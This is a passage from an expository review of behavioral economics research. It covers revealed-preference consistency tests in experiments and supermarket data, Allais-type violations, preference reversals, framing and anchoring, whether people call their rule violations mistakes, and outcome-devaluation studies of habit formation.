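Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran the test outside the university laboratory. They recruited 1,182 adults from an online survey panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands, and each person made 25 decisions. In every round, the person chose a position on a sloping line on the screen, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. On one line in the instructions, a person could take 20 blue points and 41 red, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red. The computer then picked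 one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, participants were paid for one of the 25 rounds, at 25 euro cents a point.

The two accounts work like two goods. A person gives up more red points for each blue point on a steep line than on a shallow one, so 25 random lines provide 25 sets of relative prices.

The participants' mean index was 0.881. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people who picked points on the lines at random, and the mean for this group was 0.659. Of the real participants, 22.8 percent never contradicted themselves and 45.2 percent scored above 0.95. People under 35 averaged 0.920, and people 65 or over averaged 0.843. Those with more education or higher incomes also scored somewhat higher.

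Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth. Their main analysis covered 517 households and used the score of whoever managed the household's finances. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18 percent more wealth among households with the same income, education, occupation and family structure. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates between 15 and 19 percent, and allowing for income in earlier years hardly changed the result. The researchers concluded that the experiment measures an ability to make good decisions that also matters outside it.

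Wealth is a demanding test of that idea, because it results from many decisions about work, saving and spending. But the estimate is imprecise, and the direction of causation is unclear. People with money may have had more practice at dividing it between risky investments, which is essentially what they did in the experiment.

### The same people at the supermarket

If consistency is a general ability, people who are consistent on a screen should also be consistent when they buy food. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They used membership cards to identify 6,144 people who had bought both meat and vegetables in every month of 2019 and 2020. Of these, 1,055 came to nearby branches in the summer of 2021 for an experiment much like the Dutch one. In each of 22 rounds, participants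 chose one of 11 ways to divide 100 tokens between two accounts.

For the supermarket data, the researchers treated each month as one choice between two goods, meat and vegetables. They used the kilos of each that a customer bought and the average price per kilo. This gave each person 24 monthly choices to compare with the 22 choices in the experiment.

The mean index was nearly the same in the experiment (0.941) and the supermarket (0.946). But the correlation between a person's two scores was −0.011, which is practically zero, so the experiment captured shopping less well than the averages alone suggest. Three other measures of consistency, including the money-pump index, gave correlations between −0.007 and 0.050.

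The result might have arisen because the experiment involved gambles and the supermarket involved food. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave another 302 customers three tasks on the same kind of screen. The customers did the gamble, divided money with a stranger, and spent 50 yuan on ham and tomatoes, with a chance of receiving vouchers for the food they chose. Consistency scores on the gamble had a correlation of 0.41 with those on sharing and 0.31 with those on food. People who were consistent in the gamble therefore tended to be consistent about food too when they made both choices on a screen.

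Supermarket scores are noisy, which could hide a real connection with the experimental scores. A customer's supermarket score in one pair of years had a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.19 with their score in a different pair. When the researchers measured how closely an estimated utility function fit each person's purchases, the agreement between years improved substantially. The correlation between supermarket and experiment was still only 0.042, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

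The supermarket records also have faults that an experiment wouldn't. A customer who switches from pork to beef appears to face a higher price for "meat", even though no price has changed. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with only pork and leafy vegetables and got similar results. The researchers couldn't see what people bought elsewhere, and most of these customers were shopping for families of three or more.

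Customers' tastes also changed over the year, shifting from meat towards vegetables in spring, when many vegetables are at their freshest. Combining spring and fall purchases produced more inconsistency than combining two random sets of months, though the difference was small. The test counts a kilo of vegetables as the same good all year round, so someone who wants asparagus in April and stew in November can appear inconsistent even though those preferences don't conflict. As with the dessert at noon and at eight, whether choices count as consistent depends partly on which outcomes the researcher treats as the same.

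### What chance would score

An index of 0.95 is impressive only if random choices would score much lower. Chen and colleagues simulated people who divided every budget at random. The simulated people averaged 0.635 in the experiment and 0.847 at the supermarket. The real participants' average scores were nearly equal in the two settings, so they beat random choice by about 0.31 in the experiment but by only 0.10 at the supermarket.

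Prices have to change a good deal before shoppers can contradict themselves badly. Suppose a shopper spends 10 in each of two months. Meat costs 1 per kilo and vegetables cost 1.1 in the first month, and the prices swap in the second. The most inconsistent shopper buys only the more expensive good each month, vegetables first and then meat. Each month's purchase is about 9.09 kilos, which would have cost about 9.09 in the other month. The index is therefore about 0.91, and no pair of choices at these prices can score lower. If one month's budget could buy everything the other month's could and more, the two months' choices cannot contradict each other at all.

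Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, therefore devised a test that compares a person's purchases with shuffled versions of them. It keeps each month's prices and total spending but shuffles the proportions in which the person bought the goods, so January might get June's mix of meat and vegetables. If the person had chosen the mix without regard to prices, the real order should score no better than a typical shuffled one. In an artificial example with nine purchases, the index is 0.984. Of the 362,880 possible orders, 2.49 percent score at least as high, so the result is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level but not at the stricter 1 percent level.

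The grocery purchases of 494 American consumers over two years had an average index of 0.95, yet only 30 percent of the consumers beat chance on the test at the 5 percent level. In an experiment on sharing money, 82 percent of participants did. The Chinese results were similar, with about 77 percent of the 1,055 customers beating chance in the experiment and about 23 percent at the supermarket. Those who beat chance in the experiment were no more likely than the others to do so at the supermarket.

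Failing this test doesn't mean a person chooses at random, because Cherchye and colleagues deliberately put the burden of proof on the claim that people maximize. In their simulations, the test nearly always identified approximate maximizers from 20 purchases, but the simulated prices varied up to tenfold. Supermarket prices vary much less, so even a shopper who pays close attention to them may have little opportunity to show it.

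A household's purchases can also look random even when each member chooses consistently. Cherchye and colleagues imagine a couple in which chance decides who does the weekly shopping. Ann always buys two units of cereal and one of milk, and Bob always buys one of cereal and two of milk. Both have stable preferences, but their combined receipts are indistinguishable from random choice. Ann's receipts alone would also fail the test, because she always buys the same proportions and shuffling them changes nothing.

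### Rules that imitate a utility function

Ann's purchases would score a perfect 1 on the index, and so would those of a man who buys the same basket every week out of habit and never looks at a price. His choices can't contradict each other because he never picks another basket over his usual one. Like the used-car buyer's checklist, these routines produce consistency without any search at the time of buying.

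In the Dutch experiment, a person could also score 1 by putting every point in the blue account in every round, because those choices are consistent with caring only about blue points. But this strategy is a poor way to earn money. Whenever blue points are more expensive, putting everything in the red account yields more points with the same chance of payment. Only 29 of the 1,182 participants followed the all-blue strategy almost exactly, but many others made milder versions of the mistake.

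To detect these mistakes, Choi and colleagues used the fact that the accounts were equally likely to pay, so 30 blue points and 50 red are the same gamble as 50 blue and 30 red. They added a mirror image of each real decision, with the colors swapped in both the prices and the choice, and calculated the index for all 50 decisions together. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. In the Chinese experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test were better at avoiding such mistakes but did not have a significantly higher ordinary index.

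Splitting the points equally between the accounts is a more sensible rule, and it too scores 1. It protects the person completely against bad luck, so an extremely cautious person might choose it, but someone might also choose it because it is easy. Chen and colleagues looked for people who stayed close to an equal split whenever the two prices were similar. About a quarter did so in the gamble, and about a quarter in the sharing task. Of those who did it in the gamble, 45 percent also did it when sharing money, compared with 20 percent of the rest. People who prefer safety might also tend to prefer fairness, but Chen and colleagues think it more likely that people carried a rule from one screen to a similar one. If so, part of the correlation between the tasks comes from shared rules rather than from a general ability to maximize.

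*As If*, a 2024 paper by Geoffroy de Clippel, Ryan Oprea and Kareen Rozen, provides more direct evidence from an experiment. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, people whose choices were consistent with utility maximization often relied on simple rules that mimic the properties of a utility function. In an investment experiment by Halevy and Mayraz, most people preferred to set a rule for selecting portfolios rather than decide case by case. Halevy and Mayraz point out that economists who describe consistent people "as if" they maximized utility could equally describe them as if they followed a decision rule, because maximizing utility is itself one such rule.

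Choi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may adopt a simple rule because a problem is complex, and that the ranking a researcher infers from their choices may then differ from what they really prefer. In the Chinese experiment the mean index rose with practice, from 0.967 in the first 11 rounds to 0.981 in the last 11, but this could mean either that people worked out what they wanted or that they settled on a rule.

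Such a rule may come from careful thought, as the doctor's rule for antibiotics did. But receipts don't show whether a shopper once worked out how much meat the family eats or just copied a parent's shopping list.

### Near enough to maximizing

Economists who defend the theory don't expect people's choices to be perfectly consistent. Hal Varian argued in 1991 that exact maximization is not a very interesting hypothesis, and that economists should ask whether people come close enough for the theory to be a useful approximation. Polisson and Quah expect any sufficiently rich dataset to contain some contradictions. People misread prices, click on the wrong point and forget what they have at home, but an economist can still predict that they will buy less meat when its price doubles.

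This is a good answer to anyone who thinks one contradiction refutes the theory. It is also a reasonable answer to the evidence about rules, as long as the theory claims only that people buy things as if they followed it.

Judging whether choices are close enough to consistent still requires a cut-off. Varian suggested 0.95 and admitted that his reasons were mainly sentimental. Others use 0.90 or 0.99. Any of these cut-offs is harder to meet at prices that expose contradictions than at prices that hide them. In the experiments, most people's choices are clearly much closer to consistent than chance would produce. The same may be true of most of the shoppers, but their purchases don't provide enough evidence to tell.

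Cherchye and colleagues also tested the American consumers against a stricter version of the theory, in which every dollar left over after the groceries is worth the same amount to the consumer. This version rules out many spending patterns that the general theory allows, and the median index fell from 0.97 to 0.84. But the share of consumers who beat chance at the 5 percent level rose from 30 to 39 percent, because random purchases fit the stricter version even worse. The stricter test therefore gave better evidence that consumers maximize utility, although most of them still failed to beat chance.

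## Choices that contradict each other, and whether people call them mistakes

Supermarket prices seldom give shoppers much chance to contradict themselves. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have tested for contradictions with questions, mostly about gambles, and many people give answers that no single utility function can fit. Researchers still disagree about whether these answers are mistakes. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put two such questions to the American statistician Leonard Savage, who was developing a theory of rational choice. Savage's answers broke a rule of his own theory. He changed his mind and later wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

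### Gambles with a shared part

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a version of Allais's questions with smaller prizes, in Israeli pounds. A typical family then lived on about 3,000 pounds a month. The gambles are easiest to follow as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 |
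| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| C | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Of 72 people, 82 percent chose B over A, and 83 percent chose C over D. But A differs from B in exactly the way C differs from D. Tickets 35 to 100 pay 2,400 under both A and B, and nothing under both C and D, so they are no reason to prefer either gamble in a pair.

Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, rules out this combination. It values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding up the results, so the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. Preferring B to A means that

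*u*(2,400) > 0.33*u*(2,500) + 0.66*u*(2,400) + 0.01*u*(0)

Taking 0.66*u*(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34*u*(2,400) > 0.33*u*(2,500) + 0.01*u*(0). Preferring C to D requires the reverse.

The choices break the independence axiom. If someone prefers gamble *p* to gamble *q*, the axiom requires them to prefer *αp* + (1 − *α*)*r* to *αq* + (1 − *α*)*r*, for any third gamble *r* and any probability *α* strictly between 0 and 1. In the example, *α* is 0.34 and *r* is whatever the last 66 tickets pay.

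Someone who makes the Allais choices may still have a stable ranking of the gambles, such as B, A, C, D, and always choose by it. But they couldn't have arrived at that ranking by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. Perhaps they put a special value on certainty, which only B offers.

Kahneman and Tversky also found that 80 percent of people preferred 3,000 for sure to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, while 65 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Economists call this the common ratio effect, because the second question divides both probabilities by the same number, in this case four. Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, note that people who maximize expected utility but make random errors can produce similar results. The difference in expected utility is also divided by four,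 and people make more errors when two options are nearly equal. Under the error formula economists commonly use, a group with identical utilities that picked the sure 3,000 80 percent of the time would pick the 25 percent chance of 3,000 about 59 percent of the time, but only 35 percent of people did. Such errors could explain part of the shift, but not why most people chose the riskier gamble in the second question. They can't explain the ticket choices at all, because A and B differ in expected utility by the same amount as C and D.

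The Allais pattern depends heavily on the prizes and how the choices are presented. In 2020, Ruggeri and colleagues asked 4,098 people in 19 countries Kahneman and Tversky's questions and replicated most of the original results, though often more weakly. But Blavatskyy and colleagues, who reviewed 81 experiments on Allais's questions in 2022, called the effect fragile. It appeared mainly when the prizes were large and hypothetical, and under some conditions people showed the opposite pattern.

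We can also learn little from the experiments about how often people contradict expected utility elsewhere, because researchers choose the gambles to expose contradictions. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if researchers instead draw the prizes at random from a continuous range, any set of answers will almost certainly fit some utility function. In one large collection of such choices, none of 4,741 people contradicted the theory, because none of them faced questions that could have shown a contradiction. If we also assume that people prefer more money to less, 2,035 of them did face such questions, and 414 gave contradictory answers.

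### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose one bet over another but ask for more money to give up the one they rejected. A typical pair was a safe bet, with 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and 1 of losing $1, and a long shot, with 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 of losing $1.50. On average the safe bet pays $3.86 and the long shot $3.85. Of 173 people in the first experiment, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet.

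In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that careless experiments caused the effect. They paid people according to their answers and tested many other explanations. People who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 70 percent of the time with real money and 56 percent without it. People who chose the long shot priced the safe bet higher only 13 percent of the time with real money and 11 percent without it. Random errors alone would not normally produce such a lopsided pattern.

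Many later experiments have found the same thing, which makes preference reversal one of the most reliable results in this field. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman estimated in 1990 that cycles among the options account for only about a tenth of reversals, and that most happen because people set too high a price on the long shot. The $16 prize seems to influence people more when they have to answer in dollars than when they choose. In another experiment from 1990, Chu and Chu traded with people at the prices they had stated, so people lost money when they contradicted themselves. With that experience, the reversals largely disappeared.

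### Preferences that go in a circle

A cycle like the driver's among bridge, tunnel and ferry contradicts any stable ranking. In 1969 Tversky tried to produce cycles with five gambles. The prize fell from $5 to $4 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24 in steps of 1 in 24. He drew the chances as slices of a wheel, so neighboring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. A person who ignores such small differences will prefer the $5 gamble to the $4.75 one, the $4.75 one to the $4.50 one, and so on down to $4. But the same person may choose the $4 gamble over the $5 one, because the difference between their chances is easy to see. Tversky picked eight of 18 students because they seemed prone to this pattern, and asked them to choose between the gambles in each pair 20 times. Most of the eight produced cycles, based on which gamble each student chose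 more often in each pair.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that this evidence isn't enough. Suppose someone's mood moves them equally often among three rankings: *a* above *b* above *c*, *b* above *c* above *a*, and *c* above *a* above *b*. None of these contains a circle. Yet the person will choose *a* over *b* two times in three, *b* over *c* two times in three, and *c* over *a* two times in three. A better test uses the fact that any ranking with *a* above *b* and *b* above *c* also has *a* above *c*. If every choice comes from some ranking, the probabilities must satisfy

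*P*(*a* over *b*) + *P*(*b* over *c*) − *P*(*a* over *c*) ≤ 1

In the example, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, or 1. Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the supposed cycles were consistent with changing rankings of this kind. This is a strong reply to the claim that people have circular preferences, but a weaker defense of coherence, because someone whose ranking changes from minute to minute isn't maximizing one utility function either.

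Some cycles may come from a wish to avoid regret. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes three options. The bold gamble has a 40 percent chance of paying €24 and otherwise pays €5, the middling gamble has a 70 percent chance of paying €14 and otherwise pays €3, and the sure option pays €9. A person may choose the middling gamble over the bold one for fear of getting €5 when they could have had €14. They may choose the sure €9 over the middling gamble for fear of ending up with €3, and the bold gamble over the sure €9 for fear of missing €24. In 1991, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden offered 100 people the same options at half these amounts in pounds, and 21 of them made this cycle of choices. Some of the 21 may have done so by accident, which is hard to rule out when people make each choice only once.

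### Wording and arbitrary prices

Framing effects occur when people choose differently because the same options are worded or laid out differently. In the best-known example, from 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When people read that the first program would save 200 and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, 72 percent chose the first. When others read that 400 would die under the first program, only 22 percent chose it. In 2014, a large replication project found the effect again across 36 groups of participants, at roughly half its original size. Some critics argue that the two descriptions aren't equivalent, because people may take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200".

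That objection doesn't apply to a framing effect that Herweg and colleagues found with gambles. One gamble had a 20 percent chance of paying €30, a 42 percent chance of paying €9 and a 38 percent chance of paying nothing. The other had the same chance of paying €30, but a 38 percent chance of paying €9 and a 42 percent chance of paying nothing, which made it plainly worse. When the display showed what each gamble would pay for every range of winning numbers, 52 percent of 237 people picked the worse gamble at least once in two such questions. When it listed each gamble's prizes in order of size, none of 112 people did.

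Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) suggested that people may have no value in mind until someone proposes a number. They asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, say whether they would buy various products at that price, and then state the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest digits offered $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. In another experiment, people demanded more money to listen to an unpleasant noise after seeing a higher starting price, but they asked for more when the noise lasted longer, whatever price they had seen.

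The researchers called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". People who behave this way could do well on the GARP test of spending, because it checks only whether purchases are consistent with each other. Evidence for the anchoring effect is mixed. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found little sign of it in 2012, and the effect was smaller in a 2014 repeat of the noise experiment than in the original. In 2019 Yoon, Fong and Dimoka combined earlier studies with new ones and concluded that arbitrary numbers do affect what people will pay.

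### Three explanations

Perhaps people often have no stable preference and put one together when asked. Framing and anchoring effects support this view most, because irrelevant details change the answer. Preference reversals support it too, though a person might know which bet they like and just be bad at setting prices.

Alternatively, people may have stable preferences that expected utility doesn't describe. This explanation fits the Allais choices well when they are frequent and mostly go in one direction. It may also fit cycles caused by regret, though preferences that cycle don't rank the options, so no utility function can represent them.

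A third possibility is that people have stable preferences but make errors when choosing. This fits both the reanalysis of Tversky's cycles and the finding that reversals disappear once people lose money by them. Choices alone often can't show which of the three explanations is right, so some researchers have asked people whether they want to change their choices.

### The rules people say they want

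In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted each of several rules to choose for them. They explained the rules with colored circles that stood for unknown gambles. Under transitivity, for example, someone who chose blue over orange and orange over green would automatically get blue over green. They also offered opposite rules, such as one that would give this person green. Participants wanted the standard rules about 85 percent of the time and the opposite rules about 10 percent.

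The participants then chose among gambles that the researchers had selected to produce contradictions. Wanting a rule didn't help people follow it, since they broke rules they had wanted in 30 percent of cases and rules they had declined in 24 percent. Whenever someone had broken a rule they wanted, the researchers showed them the rule and their choices side by side and let them change the choices, drop the rule, or leave the conflict as it was.

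The experiment covered four rules besides transitivity and independence. "Irrelevant alternatives" means that removing an option a person didn't choose should not change their choice. "Consistency" means making the same choice when the same pair comes up again. "Dominance" means never taking a gamble that is plainly worse. "Branch independence" means that the part two gambles share should not affect the choice between them, which is what the Allais tickets test. The table gives the outcome of each conflict in percent, omitting a few cases in which people did something else.

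| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Independence | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Dominance | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| All | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. But people may change an answer simply because a rule on the screen disagrees with it. Responses to the opposite rules show how often this happens, since people who had accepted one changed their choices to fit it in 20 percent of conflicts. In an online follow-up with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 31 percent of conflicts, the same rate as for its opposite.

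*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyzed the laboratory data rule by rule, accounting for repeated choices by the same person. It confirmed that people wanted the standard rules much more than the opposite ones. But people were reliably more willing to revise their choices to follow a standard rule than to follow its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Consistency may be a third, because people corrected most of their violations of it, but so few had accepted its opposite that there was little to compare.

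Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment with 451 people that tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. Participants who had wanted to follow the rule but broke it corrected 21 percent of their violations on average, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. This confirms the difference, but most violations stayed uncorrected. Also, 51 percent of participants had accepted the opposite rule, which suggests that many misunderstood the rules or agreed to whatever they saw. The result for transitivity still depends on the 41 conflicts in the original laboratory experiment.

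People may leave a conflict alone for reasons other than standing by their choices. Bayle and colleagues point out that independence, branch independence and dominance all involve combining gambles, and people may not see that they have broken one of these rules even when it is explained to them. People also get tired. In a version of the original experiment with more conflicts to review, participants left 33 percent of them alone at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last.

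Changing a choice to follow a rule also doesn't prove that the person had a stable preference all along. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said that the choices that broke the rule were the ones they had found hardest, and that they had changed them all to match it. This person may have had no preference in those cases and used the rule to decide.

### Violations that people stand by

Herweg and colleagues suspected that including silly opposite rules had made the standard rules look good, so they left the opposites out. They called the rules "choice assistants" and used gambles in which a person might have a reason to break a rule, such as avoiding regret. They also let participants reconsider all the relevant choices, including those that broke no rule. On average, 61 percent of the 237 participants wanted a given rule. The share ranged from 83 percent for dominance to 40 percent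 for branch independence.

The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ended up neither wanting nor following it. About 70 percent of the violations that fit either definition were intentional, including 73 percent of those for transitivity and a little under half of those for dominance. The researchers could classify fewer than half of the individual participants. Of those, 24 percent never broke a rule, 24 percent broke rules only by mistake, and 52 percent broke at least one intentionally.

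"Intentional" is a generous label for some of these cases, since it includes anyone who declined a rule at the start, broke it and then changed nothing, perhaps because they didn't care. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only violations by people who wanted to follow the rule. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, to 43 percent for transitivity. So the two studies disagree partly because they counted different people.

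The studies also used different gambles. Bayle and colleagues note that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three transitivity problems, one option was clearly better, so anyone who broke the rule had probably not been paying attention. In Herweg's problems, people who dislike regret had a reason to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each result could be right for the gambles used.

For the Allais questions, Bayle and colleagues cite experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, who repeated a small study that Slovic and Tversky published in 1974. Humphrey and Kruse had 147 people answer a pair of Allais questions for real money. Those who broke the independence rule then read Savage's case for following it, and those who followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Everyone then answered again.

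About 41 percent of people broke the rule both before and after reading an argument about it. At first they broke it almost equally often in each direction, which is consistent with random error. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations were in the direction Allais defended. Savage's argument changed the answers of 53 percent of the people who read it, and Allais's changed those of 36 percent. So many people switched that few can have had firm preferences at the start. But after thinking about it, a substantial minority settled on the Allais pattern, which is hard to call a careless mistake.

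### Similar errors without any risk

Some odd choices between gambles may come from the difficulty of valuing them rather than from attitudes to risk. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this by removing the risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes in which, for example, 90 boxes contained $25 and ten were empty. In the risky version, they would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a "mirror", they would receive the average of all the boxes, in this case $22.50 for certain.

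The experiment tested two related patterns that Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory also tries to explain, but not the Allais choices, reversals or cycles themselves. People tend to overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones, with the reverse for losses, and they give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Among the 184 people in the main experiment, the first pattern was about 97 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles, and the extra weight on losses was about 80 percent as strong. People who misjudged the mirrors more also tended to value the gambles further from their average payouts, with a correlation of 0.68. Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Oprea concluded that people were using shortcuts to avoid working out the value at all, rather than failing at the arithmetic.

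Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu argue, in a critique described on the blog Data Colada, that the experiment mostly measured confusion. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median person valued the mirrors correctly and the gambles as prospect theory predicts. Across Oprea's experiments, 21 percent of people gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies. The critics add that careless people tend to answer near the middle of a scale. Such people would overvalue a 10 percent chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and undervalue a 90 percent chance, which is worth $22.50, so carelessness alone can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts.

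Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the task, and that errors fell sharply as people worked through them. Even among people who made no errors on these questions, the mean valuation of the mirrors differed from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts for gambles, and people's errors in valuing mirrors predicted how they valued gambles.

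The two sides' figures are compatible because most people who understood the task valued the mirrors correctly, while the rest tended to err in the same direction. But careless answers would also push the mean that way, and someone who is careless with mirrors is likely to be careless with gambles. Oprea's reply therefore shows that the pattern persists among people with perfect scores, but not that shortcuts cause it.

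*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to the common ratio effect. One question offered $23 for sure or an 80 percent chance of $30, and another offered a 20 percent chance of $23 or a 16 percent chance of $30. The riskless versions replaced each chance with a calculation, such as 0.8 × $30, and people would receive the result for certain. People chose the safer option 17 percentage points more often when it was certain, and the corresponding gap in the riskless versions was 14 points.

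The resemblance weakened sharply when people first had to write down what each option would pay. They then made mistakes in 11 percent of the riskless choices, down from 24 percent, while the common ratio effect in the real gambles remained at 15 points. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the resemblance arose mainly because people mistook the riskless tasks for gambles. In the real gambles, the effect was stronger among people who had described the options correctly (15 points) than among those who had not (8 points).

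This suggests that people have a real preference that expected utility doesn't describe. But the written check missed about a quarter of the outright mistakes in the riskless tasks, and it may miss more in gambles, where there is more to misunderstand.

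## Laboratory tests of whether actions follow the worth of their outcome

Choices between gambles show what people prefer when they stop to compare two options. But people have done most everyday things many times before, and may repeat them without comparing anything. Psychologists test for this with outcome devaluation, a method they took from experiments Adams and Dickinson ran on rats in the early 1980s.

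### Rats and unwanted food

A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, experimenters then make the pellets less appealing to the rat, either by letting it eat as many as it likes in its home cage or by following a meal of pellets with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering any pellets.

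Withholding the pellets prevents the rat from learning anything new about them during the test. If pressing still produced food, even a rat that relied only on stored values would slow down after a few unpleasant mouthfuls. Without food, a rat will press less for unwanted pellets than for wanted ones only if it knows that pressing produces pellets and takes into account how little it now wants them. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) set out this reasoning and review the results in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Rats adjust after moderate training but not after long training. The usual explanation is that repetition strengthens a link between the box and pressing, until being in the box is enough to trigger a press.

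Long training doesn't always have this effect, even in rats. Rats that can choose between two responses during training remain goal-directed after extensive practice. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) also cites several rodent studies that had trouble replicating earlier results.

### Extra practice in people

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the rat experiment for 31 people in a brain scanner. Abstract patterns on a screen showed whether a key press could earn M&Ms or corn chips. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed, and pressed the keys again in a test where no snacks appeared. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were full of, but the three-day group kept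 pressing for it. Activity in the posterior putamen, a region deep in the brain that researchers associate with habit, had increased during training.

For years this was the only experiment in which extra practice alone had made people less sensitive to the worth of an outcome. De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to reproduce the effect.

In their first experiment, 74 Cambridge students wore electrodes on both wrists. A white square on the left of the screen meant that an unpleasant shock to the left wrist was coming, and the student had three-quarters of a second to cancel it by pressing the left foot pedal. A square on the right worked the same way for the right wrist, and a square in the middle meant no shock. One group practiced with each signal twice and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the student that no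 more shocks would come there, and showed the signals again.

Responses for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 percent on average, compared with 2 percent for the other wrist. Anyone acting purely from habit would have kept pressing both pedals. The difference between the wrists did not depend significantly on how much people had practiced.

The other four experiments varied the reward, the way it lost its value and the amount of practice.

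| What people worked for | How it lost its value | People in each group | Practice compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | Researchers disconnected one wrist | 36 and 38 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise | Researchers removed one earpiece | 24, 24 and 24 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins worth points | Researchers announced a "stock market crash" | 43, all with both amounts | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
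| M&Ms or corn chips | People ate their fill | 33 and 31 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| M&Ms or popcorn | People ate their fill | 24 and 27 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

None of the experiments showed that more practice made people less flexible. In the noise experiment, the group with 48 trials adjusted less than the group with four, which hinted at such an effect, but the group with 96 trials did not. The last two experiments, in New York and Amsterdam, copied the snack task. In New York, people with one day of practice slowed down by 0.24 presses a second for the unwanted snack, and people with three days slowed down by 0.40, so the longer-trained group adjusted slightly more, if anything.

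The replications differed from the original in small ways. The researchers reminded people on each day of training that they need not press if they wanted no more of a snack, which may have kept the three-day group thinking about the food. But the timing of this instruction could also explain the original result, because Tricomi's participants received it only on the first day. The one-day group therefore heard it on the day of the test, and the three-day group heard it two days before.

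The replication attempts also took place outside a scanner, where people have less noise and stress to distract them. In *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain* (2023), Gera, Bar Or and colleagues, including Tricomi, therefore repeated the task in a scanner with 123 people, four times the original number. They registered their plan in advance and expected to replicate Tricomi's finding, but found no effect of the length of training. Pool and colleagues (2022) had also found no effect in a study run at several laboratories.

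Researchers can also test for habit by giving people rewards whether or not they do anything. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports that this test didn't detect habits after three days of training either.

### People who kept pressing

Individuals varied widely around these averages. Pool and colleagues sorted participants by how much they had adjusted and found that most people in both groups had hardly adjusted at all. They suggested that the snack task creates habits within a single day, so two more days add little. People who reported more worry and anxiety were more likely to persist, although the researchers had not planned these analyses.

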